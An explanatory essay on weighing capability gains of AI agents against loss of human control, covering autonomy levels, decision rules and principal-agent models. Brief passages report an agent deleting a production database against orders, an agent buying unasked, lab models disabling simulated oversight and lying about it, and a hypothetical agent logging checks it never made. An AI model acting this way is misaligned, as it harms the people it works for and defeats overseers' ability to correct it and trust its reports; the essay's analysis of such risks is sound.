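# Weighing AI capability gains against loss of control when systems are deployed across many organisations

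## The decision and the people who make it

Companies and public bodies increasingly hand work to AI systems that need little supervision. A more capable system, or the same system with more freedom to act, generally gets more done, and this extra useful output is the organisation's capability gain. More freedom also gives people fewer chances to catch and stop mistakes. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates such a system must therefore decide how many organisations should use it, for which tasks, and how much it may do before a person checks its work.

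### Agents and autonomy

Most of these systems are AI agents, which plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that experts from over 30 countries and international bodies advised on, describes how agents are usually built. Software connects a general-purpose model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to a memory, a web browser and whatever else the job requires. This software lets the model send an email as well as draft one.

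An agent's principal is the person or organisation it should act for, which may not be the one making the request. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a "user" as any person or machine that asks an agent for something. A purchasing agent can therefore be the user of a payments agent, while the firm that runs both is the principal.

Autonomy is how far an agent may decide and act without a person's approval. It raises output because human attention is usually the slow part of the work. An agent that does not need approval after every step can work through the night, and a single employee can start twenty of them. Working without approval also creates the risk. *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety Report, as saying, "Having AIs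 that are more autonomous means less oversight." A chatbot's error stays on the screen until somebody acts on it, but an agent's mistaken email may have gone out before anyone notices. Where several agents work together, one may already have built on another's mistake.

### Degrees of losing control

Loss of control is a state, partial or complete, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent harm. Writers disagree about how severe the loss must be for the term to apply. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a low threshold, with humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) set a much higher one, with systems outside anyone's control and "no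 clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues changed the test to whether regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible", although their glossary keeps the older phrase. The new wording includes emergencies in which regaining control is extremely costly but possible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on the difference between costly and impossible.

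In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the boundary from the literature. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate economic damage. Four ended in human extinction, which they call Strict loss of control. The other eight were Bounded, meaning very harmful and hard to contain, but containable. Below both they put Deviation, which covers small failures that people can stop cheaply. They capped it at roughly $1.4 billion in damage, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. Two of their examples of Deviation are a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought a product when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

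Stix and colleagues do not count Deviation as loss of control, partly for the weak reason that none of the 12 scenarios was that small.

People who write scenarios write about disasters, so their scenarios were unlikely to include small events. The chart behind the classification also uses one money estimate for both axes, severity and persistence, so it doesn't separate a short, expensive failure from a long, cheap one. For a firm deciding what to let an agent do, the wiped database belongs on the scale, because nobody stopped the deletion in time and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some such events may be early warnings of worse ones.

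Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, have a more basic complaint, which is that hardly anyone in this debate defines control before discussing its loss. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, leaving out goals that would come about anyway (nobody controls the sunrise). It has four requirements:

- an ability to set goals and to change them;
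- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- goals further down the organisation that fit the goals above them.

An accounts department, for example, wants to pay only what the firm owes. If its AI agent settles 3,000 invoices a day and staff can examine 40, the department still has a review process but can no longer check most payments. It is losing control, even though the agent hasn't deceived anyone or seized anything.

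On this account, control always depends on who holds it and at what level. A clerk may have lost control of individual payments while the finance director still controls the monthly total. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, as when fabricated evidence overwhelms a court. The definition is so broad that a firm that keeps missing its sales targets would seem to meet it, so it cannot by itself identify the losses that should count against an AI system. It does help to place losses on a scale of severity. At the bottom, one agent exceeds its instructions and its owner corrects the problem the same day. Further up, a firm cannot switch its agents off without halting its business. At the top, people in general cannot recover their authority by any means.

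Experts disagree sharply about how likely outcomes at the top of the scale are. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for them: systems capable enough to undermine control, a tendency to use those capabilities that way, and a deployment that lets them do so. They judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, but they published in February 2026, before that year's agent incidents. They also distinguish a passive form, in which people rely on AI systems so heavily that they gradually lose control. They cite a clinical study that illustrates how this could begin. After several months of AI-assisted diagnosis, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided.

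### Deployment scope

Deploying organisations can do most about the third condition, opportunity. Deployment scope describes how much opportunity a system has: how many organisations use it, in which sectors, for which tasks and with which permissions. A system has a narrow scope if one architect's practice uses it to summarise minutes, but the same system has a wide scope if 5,000 firms, some of them electricity suppliers, let it change settings on live equipment.

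Bengio and colleagues use a similar list for a single deployment: how critical the setting is, what the system can access, and what it is authorised to do. Stix and colleagues recommend starting with these outside factors because researchers have not agreed which capabilities are dangerous, or at what level. Their main rule is least privilege, an old computer security principle that a system should get only the permissions its task needs. The rule also limits how useful a system can be, since an agent without access to the payment system cannot make payments for people.

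Neither list has an entry for the number of organisations, though Stix and colleagues ask deployers to check whether a failure could spread through connected systems. The number should have its own entry because agents that share an underlying model may fail in the same way. Bengio and colleagues raise this possibility but note that evidence from deployed systems is still limited.

Permissions and autonomy are easy to confuse. An agent's permissions determine whether it can pay a bill of up to £5,000 at all, and its autonomy determines whether it has to ask first.

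### One invoice at five levels

Feng and colleagues divide autonomy into five levels by the role left to the user. Suppose a regular supplier's invoice arrives for £4,800 of office chairs, with a new bank account number. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have altered the invoice.

| Level | User's role | What happens to the invoice | What the clerk can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
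| 1 | Operator | The clerk checks the invoice and makes the payment. The agent looks things up or fills in a form on request. | Everything. The agent carries out nothing without her say-so. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the job. The agent matches the invoice to the order and drafts the payment, and the clerk checks the bank details. | Edit the agent's work, or take it over at any moment. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the job and asks the clerk for what she knows, such as whether the supplier mentioned a new bank. | Pause the agent and request changes. She may have no means of taking over. |
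| 4 | Approver | The agent does the whole job and seeks a yes only when it gets stuck or reaches an action on a list, say any payment above £1,000. | Approve or refuse. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent checks the invoice, decides and pays. | Read the log, or switch the agent off. |

At the first two levels the clerk has the account number in front of her. At level 3 she hears about the change only if the agent consults her about it. At level 4 she gets a request to approve a £4,800 payment to a familiar name, perhaps her sixtieth request that day. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping" at this level, and some evidence supports them. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions and corrected wrong ones less often when correcting took extra effort. Labelling data is very different from paying bills, but a clerk who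 has to telephone the supplier before she can refuse a payment faces the same temptation to avoid the extra work.

At level 5 the off-switch stops the next payment. This one has gone.

The steps between levels are therefore uneven, and Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one easy approval may be about as risky as one that needs none. They see a case for level 5 in closed test environments, where mistakes cannot have effects outside, and in work so complex that human involvement makes the result worse. Their levels are based on argument and worked illustrations, so they describe agents but don't measure how much harm each level causes.

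### Who decides, and what each can see

Three parties set the scope and the autonomy, and each sees a different part of the picture.

The developer chooses who gets access to the model and on what terms. It knows what went into training, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and it keeps much of this private, sometimes for good commercial or security reasons. It knows less about how the model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, where models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can narrow access later, but it loses that ability if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

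The deploying firm grants the agent permissions and chooses its level of autonomy within the limits the product allows. The firm knows what the task is worth and what a wrong payment would cost, but it usually cannot inspect how the agent was trained. It also has no regular way to learn that the same agent recently failed at another firm.

A government can limit both developers and the firms that deploy their systems, by restricting a release or by forbidding certain permissions in places such as power stations. It also has the least direct knowledge of the three and depends on what the other two disclose. The law now compels some disclosure. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that frontier developers must identify and report. Bengio and colleagues describe the remaining difficulty as an "evidence dilemma", in which early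 rules may prove useless or harmful, but later ones may arrive after the damage.

Better information would not be enough to make the three agree, because they do not bear the same costs. An externality is a cost that an organisation's decision imposes on others and that the organisation does not count. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm moves its supplier payments from level 2 to level 5. It saves £30,000 a year in staff time and expects to lose £10,000 to misdirected payments, so it expects to gain £20,000. But whenever the agent pays a fraudster, a real supplier waits weeks for its money and borrows to cover wages, which costs the suppliers £25,000 a year in total. The firm and its suppliers together are £5,000 a year worse off, but the firm still has a financial reason to make the change because it counts only its own gain.

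Liability could make the firm bear the suppliers' loss, but Bengio and colleagues report that legal responsibility for many AI harms remains unclear. Competition also discourages caution. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and a firm that keeps its clerks may have to compete with one that has let its clerks go.

### Capability and autonomy are separate choices

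Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from the model's capability. They illustrate this by taking one research request through all five levels of autonomy with the same model, tools and computer environment. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only operate a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unwatched. So a strong model that drafts payments at level 2 may expose a firm to less risk than a weak model that has the bank password at level 5.

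The separation is real but incomplete. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen permissions as systems improve. Faster agents also produce more requests than people can read, which moves level 4 towards level 5 without anyone choosing it. A limit on autonomy also works only if the agent cannot get round it. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done.

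Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, possibly a government agency, certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent with evidence of how it behaves, the body would test it, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after a significant change to the agent's tools or surroundings. The proposed test starts with no human help and adds help until the agent reaches a pass mark. The help it needed determines its level, which makes the level depend on capability again. A clumsy agent built to run alone could get a low rating because it fails without assistance, but that failure is not a reason to supervise it less.

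Even with one model, an organisation has many possible arrangements to choose from, each with a different gain and risk. It needs a rule for choosing among them. It could compare only the arrangements on the Pareto frontier, where no objective can improve without another getting worse, or it could first rule out every arrangement above a fixed risk limit.

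## Methods for choosing between conflicting objectives

Economists and mathematicians have devised several rules for choosing between conflicting objectives, and these rules can lead to different choices from the same figures. In an invented example, a government is deciding how many firms may use a new AI agent and whether a person must approve the agent's actions. For each of six options, its advisers have estimated the capability gain across all firms in a year and the probability of a serious event in that year, meaning a loss of control that does heavy damage beyond the firm where it starts. The example uses a government so that the figures can include externalities that a single firm would leave out.

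| Option | Who uses the agent, and how | Yearly gain | Yearly probability of a serious event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody | $0 | 0% |
| B | 100 firms, with human approval | $4bn | 0.1% |
| C | 100 firms, autonomous | $6bn | 0.5% |
| D | 5,000 firms, with human approval | $20bn | 0.8% |
| E | 5,000 firms, autonomous | $30bn | 3% |
| F | 1,000 firms, autonomous | $12bn | 1% |

In the formulas below, G(x) is the yearly gain from option x and p(x) is its yearly probability of a serious event.

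### Discarding what is worse on both counts

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. With these two objectives, x dominates y if

G(x) ≥ G(y) and p(x) ≤ p(y), with at least one of the two strict.

Option D dominates option F because it has a larger gain, $20bn against $12bn, and a lower risk, 0.8% against 1%. Although F reaches only a fifth as many firms as D or E, D's risk is lower than F's because a person approves the agent's actions. The government can therefore drop F without deciding how bad a serious event would be.

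None of the other five options is dominated, because each step from A to E adds both gain and risk. They form the Pareto frontier. Doing nothing and giving 5,000 firms an unsupervised agent are equally acceptable by the dominance test, so the government needs a further rule to choose among the five.

### Putting a price on the event

The most familiar rule is the weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. Here a single weight is enough: L, the loss in billions of dollars if the event happens. The government picks the option with the highest

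V(x) = G(x) − L × p(x).

If L is 1,000, D scores highest, at 20 − 8 = 12, compared with 30 − 30 = 0 for E and 4 − 1 = 3 for B. The answer changes at the value of L where two neighbouring options score the same. E yields $10bn more than D but adds 2.2 percentage points of risk, so it is better only if 0.022 × L is less than 10, which means a loss below about $455bn. The same calculation gives the other boundaries.

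| Assumed loss from a serious event | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below about $455bn | E |
| About $455bn to $2,286bn | D |
| About $2,286bn to $4,000bn | B |
| Above $4,000bn | A |

No estimate of the loss makes C the best option. To prefer C to B, the government must think the loss is below $500bn, because C adds $2bn of gain and 0.4 points of risk. To prefer C to D, it must think the loss is above about $4,667bn. On a graph of gain against risk, C sits in a dent in the frontier, below the straight line from B to D. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that no linear weighting will ever favour an option in such a dent, however good the reasons for wanting it.

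In this example, there is little reason to want C. If gain and risk both rose in proportion to the number of firms between B and D, human approval at 2,900 firms would carry the same 0.5% risk as C but gain about $13bn instead of $6bn. A government drawn to C should first check whether it has left out intermediate options. Sometimes none exist, as when a country has one electricity grid and the agent either runs it or doesn't. In such cases, being unable to select C is a real limitation of a decision rule.

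Critics object more broadly that pricing a catastrophe hides a value judgement inside what looks like an estimate. To set L, somebody must decide how much money a death counts for, whether deaths abroad count equally, and how much to add for irreparable damage. An adviser who sets L at $500bn instead of $400bn has chosen D over E, and a minister who sees only the final ranking cannot tell that the adviser made this choice.

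Defenders of pricing answer that nobody can avoid judging how large the loss is. A minister who refuses to name a figure but picks D over E is acting as if the loss were at least $455bn. It is better to show her the table of boundaries, because she then has to judge only whether the loss falls between $455bn and $2,286bn, and people may agree on that even if they would never agree on an exact figure.

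Combining objectives into a single score works well for damage that money can roughly measure, but less well for the worst outcomes. Economists who model growth against the risk of extinction must put a value on survival before they get any result. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) gives conditions under which a single score is justified: the objectives must be measurable, comparable in a common unit, stable across contexts, and legitimately tradeable. The paper is about how an AI system should choose its actions, but the conditions also fit deployment policy. The last condition is the hardest for deployment to meet, because the people who would suffer in a serious event are mostly not the firms that collect the gain. A weighted sum lets the firms' profit cancel other people's losses without anyone asking those people. This hardly matters when a company's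 database is wiped, because the firm can pay for the damage, but if the event kills people, no later payment makes the trade legitimate.

### Setting a limit

A risk limit removes the worst risks from the bargaining. Mathematicians call the method the epsilon-constraint, after the Greek letter ε that stands for the limit:

choose the x with the highest G(x), subject to p(x) ≤ ε.

With a limit of 0.5%, only A, B and C qualify, and C has the highest gain. The choice is A for limits below 0.1%, B from 0.1%, C from 0.5%, D from 0.8% and E from 3%. Each option on the frontier, including C, is therefore the choice under some limit. No limit leads to F, because any limit loose enough to admit F also admits D.

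A limit has an advantage over a weighted sum when the party that benefits also supplies the estimates. A developer can make a weighted sum favour its preferred option by forecasting an enormous gain, but the forecast does not affect whether the option meets a limit. Zhou and colleagues want limits inside AI systems for a similar reason, arguing that no amount of helpfulness should make a breach of privacy acceptable. The thresholds in AI developers' safety policies are such limits, though developers mostly state them as capabilities rather than probabilities.

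The usual objection is that a limit doesn't account for how much people give up to meet it. At 0.5% the government rejects D, which would have brought another $14bn a year for 0.3 percentage points of extra risk. It would still have rejected D if the extra had been $1,400bn. The rule also ignores differences in risk below the limit, so the government chooses C over B, accepting five times the risk for another $2bn. A small revision can also change the choice. If the advisers raise their estimate of C's risk from 0.50% to 0.51%, the government has to choose B instead.

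A government can partly address this by pricing the risk that remains under the ceiling. With a limit of 0.5% and a price of $1,000bn, B scores 3 and C scores 1, so it would choose B. It can also calculate the best gain at several limits before choosing one. But if it then relaxes the limit because D looks attractive, it is trading gain against risk again, at an implied price of up to $4,667bn per event, and the limit no longer protects against a persuasive forecast. A government that wants that protection has to set the limit before the forecasts arrive and accept that this will sometimes mean giving up a large gain.

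### Putting safety first

Lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives by importance and lets a lower one count only to break ties, as a dictionary looks at the second letter only when the first letters match. With safety ranked first:

keep only the options with the lowest p(x), then choose the one among them with the highest G(x).

Ranking safety first selects A, which has no risk, without comparing the gains. Ranking gain first would select E. Under a strict safety-first rule, nothing is deployed if every deployment carries some risk, however small the risk and however large the benefit. Few people live by such a rule, since it would stop them from driving to work. A softer version treats all options below some level of risk as tied and then compares their gains, which amounts to setting a risk limit.

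Vamplew, Smith and colleagues note that no single score can represent a lexicographic preference, which is true when the objectives can vary continuously. On a short list like this one, a large enough weight has the same effect, since any loss above $4,000bn also leads to A.

### Keeping regret small

Suppose the government accepts the event probabilities but has no idea whether an event would cost $200bn or $5,000bn, or which is likelier. Minimax regret asks how much each choice would fall short of the best one once the true loss was known:

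R(x, L) = [highest V(y, L) over all options y] − V(x, L).

For each option, the government finds the largest regret across the possible losses. It then picks the option for which this figure is smallest. All figures in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Option | V if the loss is 200 | Regret | V if the loss is 5,000 | Regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
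| B | 3.8 | 20.2 | −1 | 1 | 20.2 |
| C | 5 | 19 | −19 | 19 | **19** |
| D | 18.4 | 5.6 | −20 | 20 | 20 |
| E | 24 | 0 | −120 | 120 | 120 |
| F | 10 | 14 | −38 | 38 | 38 |

C wins with 19, just ahead of D with 20 and B with 20.2. It would lose to D if the higher loss were below about $4,875bn, and to B if it were above $5,240bn. The advisers are unlikely to know the cost of a catastrophe that precisely.

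The rule also depends on options that nobody would choose. Removing E from the list lowers the best result at a loss of $200bn from 24 to 18.4. B's largest regret then drops to 14.6 while C's stays at 19, so the rule selects B. Supporters can argue that the available alternatives ought to matter because regret concerns what one gave up. In politics this dependence is still a weakness, because a lobby could shift the choice towards more risk by adding a reckless proposal to the list.

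### When the probabilities are guesses

All of these rules use p(x), which the government barely knows. An event with a yearly probability of 0.8% happens on average once in 125 years, and nobody has nearly that much experience with AI agents. The estimates for D and F differ by only 0.2 percentage points. If D's true risk were 2%, D would no longer dominate F, and the weighted sum would never select D. Its choice would switch directly from E to B at a loss of about $897bn.

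Sometimes the best option stays the same even if an estimate is badly wrong. With a loss of $1,000bn, D remains the best option until its own risk passes 1.7%, about twice the estimate. Advisers can report how wrong a figure has to be before the best option changes, which is more useful than a more precise estimate. An error that affects every estimate in the same way is more worrying. If all the probabilities are three times too low, correcting them has the same effect on the weighted sum as tripling the loss, and at $3,000bn the best option is B.

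Minimax regret avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't require odds for the two sizes of loss. But the calculation above still used the event probabilities. A government that also doubts those could add cases with higher and lower figures, but would then have to choose which cases were extreme enough to include. It may do better to find out more before it commits, especially if it could not undo the choice later.

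### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies decisions that permanently destroy something natural. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model in its simplest form, as a choice between developing a piece of land now and leaving it for the next period. Development cannot be undone. Nobody yet knows what the land will be worth developed or undeveloped, but everyone will know at the start of the next period.

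Write B₁(1) for this period's benefit from developing and B₁(0) for the benefit from holding off. The next period's benefits are B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ), where θ is the fact that nobody knows yet, and E[ ] means the average over its possible values. Developing now is worth

B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)],

because the next period's choice has gone. Holding off is worth

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

because the owner will see θ and then take the better option. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis puts the averages in first and picks the better average. The difference between the two treatments of holding off is the value of being able to learn first:

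E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The value of learning the facts before choosing is never negative, since the chooser can always make the same choice they would have made without them. This doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher concedes that using the averages "may seem irrational", and counts himself among the generations of analysts who have done it.

*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that can be preserved or cleared for farming. Someone can wait to learn whether the forest holds valuable genetic information before choosing. Preserving it is then worth 320 if it does and 60 if it holds little, while clearing it is worth 140 either way. Someone who waits therefore gets 320 in the good case and 140 in the bad one, whereas someone who commits to preserving the forest forever gets only 60 in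 the bad case.

The six options work the same way. Suppose that E is irreversible because firms dismiss the staff who used to do the work, while the government can withdraw or extend any of the other options after a year. Suppose also that a serious event would cost either $200bn, with 95% probability, or $5,000bn, with 5% probability. The government will know which by the end of the first year. The average loss is $440bn, just under the $455bn boundary, so E has the highest weighted sum, at $16.8bn a year against $16.48bn for D.

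E is worth $33.6bn over two years. If the government starts with D, it gets $16.48bn in the first year. In the second year, it moves to E and gets $24bn if the loss is small, or withdraws the agent and gets nothing if the loss is large. The second year is worth $22.8bn on average, which brings the total to $39.28bn. In Fisher's terms, the information is worth $6bn, the difference between $22.8bn and E's average of $16.8bn a year. The OECD subtracts the cost of the delay, here $0.32bn, which makes waiting worth $5.68bn.

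The best way to wait in this example is to let 5,000 firms use the agent with human approval. A complete pause (A) in the first year does much worse. Its two-year total is only $22.8bn, well below the value of going straight to E, and it doesn't pay for itself until the fourth year.

The calculation also depends on the government learning something in the first year. If it learned nothing, it would do slightly better to start with E, and the OECD stresses that delay gains nothing if the ignorance will still be there afterwards. In Fisher's model, the owner learns the facts over time, whatever the owner does. With AI agents, much of the evidence comes from using them, and D may be a poor source of evidence about E because the people approving actions catch the mistakes that an autonomous agent would make. If only autonomous use revealed the size of the loss, the government could start with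 C as a staged release, giving the system to a few users first and widening access as evidence comes in. C would score just $3.8bn in its first year, but over four years the sequence would be worth $72.2bn, against $67.2bn for E from the start. C may therefore be worth having as an experiment, even though no price on the event could justify it as a permanent policy.

Waiting can also cause permanent losses. In the OECD's example of climate policy, a government that delays controls may avoid wasting money on them, but the planet warms in the meantime and some of the damage is permanent. Similarly, a hospital that waits a year for a better diagnostic agent cannot go back and treat the patients whose tumours it missed. The case for delay therefore depends on how large these losses are compared with the permanent losses from acting now.

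Arrow and Fisher's original result covered all-or-nothing projects and projects whose benefits rise in a straight line. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, found that the result holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. The value of waiting in practice is much less clear, and the OECD found few estimates of it. One study of forests in Costa Rica concluded that uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but that it mattered considerably less than properly valuing the benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for another year was worth more than 75% of what people would pay for the clean-up, but only 158 people took part. A government could not use either result to decide how long to delay an AI agent.

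### Giving an AI system more than one objective

The same problem arises when developers train the agent. Many of them use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a reward, usually a single number, for how well it did. Suppose an invoice agent earns points for each payment it makes and loses points for each payment to a fraudster. By setting those points, the developer decides how many legitimate payments offset one fraudulent one, and the firm that uses the agent may never learn that number.

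Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, argued that a single objective is a poor basis for safe behaviour. They found that the ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks they examined for constraining AI systems all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. In standard decision theory, an agent maximises one expected utility, a single measure of how good an outcome is. Vamplew and colleagues proposed giving the agent a separate utility for each factor and a non-linear rule for choosing between actions. A risk limit is one such rule, since no gain makes up for exceeding it.

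David Silver and three colleagues took the opposite view in 2021, hypothesising that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence of every kind. They added that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals. They imagined that an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might come to understand tides, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting company. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that this example closely resembles a well-known AI safety thought experiment, in which a superintelligent system told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every resource to make them.

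In their reply, they also argue that learning about each objective separately has practical advantages. An agent that has done so can adapt quickly when people change their priorities, while one that has seen only a combined score has to learn again. The first agent can also report which trade-off it made, and it can notice when a trade-off is unfamiliar and ask for help. They imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could call a responsible person or, if it could reach nobody, shut down safely.

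They concede that a superhuman system might deceive the people overseeing it, and that having several objectives would not guarantee that anyone could manage it. Separate objectives prevent a good score on one objective from offsetting a failure on another, but they don't make the individual scores accurate. Each score is still a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. For example, an invoice agent could score perfectly on both speed and safety by recording telephone checks that it never made.

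Work on the idea has grown since. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) connects it to research on safety constraints, and *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports increasing work on aspects of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Practice has changed less. Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. According to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), even methods meant to balance helpfulness against harmlessness typically reduce both to one number. It describes a system that scored answers for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety and added the four scores with equal weights, so a gain in politeness could offset a loss in safety. *AI Alignment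 Breaks at the Edge* (2026) attributes the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness or reasoning ability that often comes with safety training, to this kind of adding.

Researchers have built some of the rules above into training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses a version of the risk limit in which the user sets weights for some objectives and the model must reach a minimum score on the others. *EvoIdeator* (2026), a system that trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, uses a scheme that its developers call lexicographic, with five primary and four secondary yes-or-no criteria. If an idea meets at least four of the primary criteria, only the primary criteria count towards its reward. Otherwise, all nine count. A strict ranking can easily go wrong when a developer converts it into a single number.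 Read literally, this formula can reverse the intended order, because an idea that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones earns 7, while an idea that meets every primary criterion earns 5.

Some researchers treat alignment with several objectives as a game with a separate reward for each, and use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to argue that training will approach the desired set of trade-offs. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains why this guarantee doesn't fully carry over to deployed systems. The theorem requires a convex target set (one without dents) and an exact best response at every step, whereas developers train neural networks with learned, approximate estimates of value. The widely used RLHF methods also don't follow Blackwell's procedure.

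Before any of this mathematics, an agent must work out which objectives apply in the situation and which of them are limits rather than preferences. Zhou and colleagues think this is the harder problem. For most invoices, the agent need only consider speed and accuracy. If an invoice gives a new bank account number, fraud becomes the main concern and the right action may be to ask the clerk. A score based on completed payments would count that as a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore want the agent to treat asking, refusing and passing a decision to a person as options on the same footing as making the payment.

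This would help with the £4,800 invoice, provided the agent recognised the warning sign. It also requires the agent to decide when a limit applies. If the agent's aims differ from the firm's, it may decide that the limit does not apply.

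## Models of one organisation delegating to a system with its own aims

An AI agent that may set its owner's limits aside poses a new version of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another, knows more about the work and wants something slightly different. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem in ordinary companies and explains why a manager can keep the right to say no and still have little control.

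### The right to overrule

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Suppose a purchasing manager has an AI agent that proposes a supplier for each order. The best supplier is worth W to the firm. The agent's preferred supplier is worth αW on average, with α below 1, because its developer trained it to put fast delivery first. With probability m the manager knows which supplier is best, and with probability s the agent has the information it needs.

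When the manager knows the best supplier, she picks it. When she doesn't, she approves whatever the agent proposes, because picking at random could be much worse. Leaving aside the cost of her time, the firm gets on average

mW + (1 − m)sαW.

If she hands the decision over, the agent picks its favourite whenever it has the information, and she can help only when it doesn't. The firm then gets

sαW + (1 − s)mW.

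The right to overrule is worth the difference, m × s × (1 − α) × W. It matters only when both of them have the information and they disagree. If W is £100, α is 0.7, s is 0.9 and m is 0.4, the right is worth £10.80 an order. If orders then multiply until the manager checks only the same share as the accounts department that could examine 40 of its 3,000 invoices, m falls to about 0.013 and the right is worth 36p an order, even though her formal authority has not changed.

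Urgency has a similar effect, since a manager investigates less and approves more when an opportunity is about to expire. Aghion and Tirole also found that the most profitable firm in their model always deliberately gives its managers too many people to supervise, because employees put less effort into finding good projects if they expect the boss to overrule them. Firms should be cautious about applying this to AI agents. How hard an agent searches depends on its training and computing budget, so an overloaded supervisor may lose control without gaining any extra initiative from the agent.

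Approving blindly makes sense only if the proposal the agent favours is usually harmless. When some proposals would do real damage, such as paying a forged invoice, an uninformed manager can still use her authority by approving nothing until the agent supplies verifiable evidence that rules those proposals out. For example, a clerk could insist that the supplier itself confirm a new bank account, because the agent's assurance that it had checked would not be enough.

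A firm can also review the agent's decisions after it has acted, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The manager then reverses a decision only if the damage it does exceeds the cost of reversal. This works for a badly worded draft but much less well for a payment that has already been sent.

### When the goal leaves something out

Aghion and Tirole take the difference between the two parties' aims as given. With AI agents, a common cause of this difference is a proxy that omits part of what the principal wants. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designer of such a proxy to someone drafting a contract, who may also lose part of a goal when turning it into workable terms. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when the omission ends up harming the principal.

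In their model, the principal cares about several attributes of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually means reducing another. The agent keeps increasing the proxy's value for as long as it can.

The paper's example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care equally about four attributes but include only advertising revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The squares of the four scores can total at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The scores below are invented to fit that limit, with a minimum of zero for each.

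| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Content diversity | Community well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Highest possible proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the platform gains, because it trades a little diversity and well-being for a lot of revenue and engagement. Once all four scores reach 5, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh any further gains in revenue and engagement. The agent continues because the proxy can still rise from 10 to 14.1.

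Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved when this must happen. Let s be the state of the world, U(s) its value to the principal and C(s) ≤ 0 the limit on resources. Suppose the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every level u. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction then makes it either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the principal's utility down to u or lower, however low u is. Diminishing returns on every attribute, with some technical conditions, are enough to make the set compact. Neither a better choice of attributes nor a different method of optimising prevents the result.

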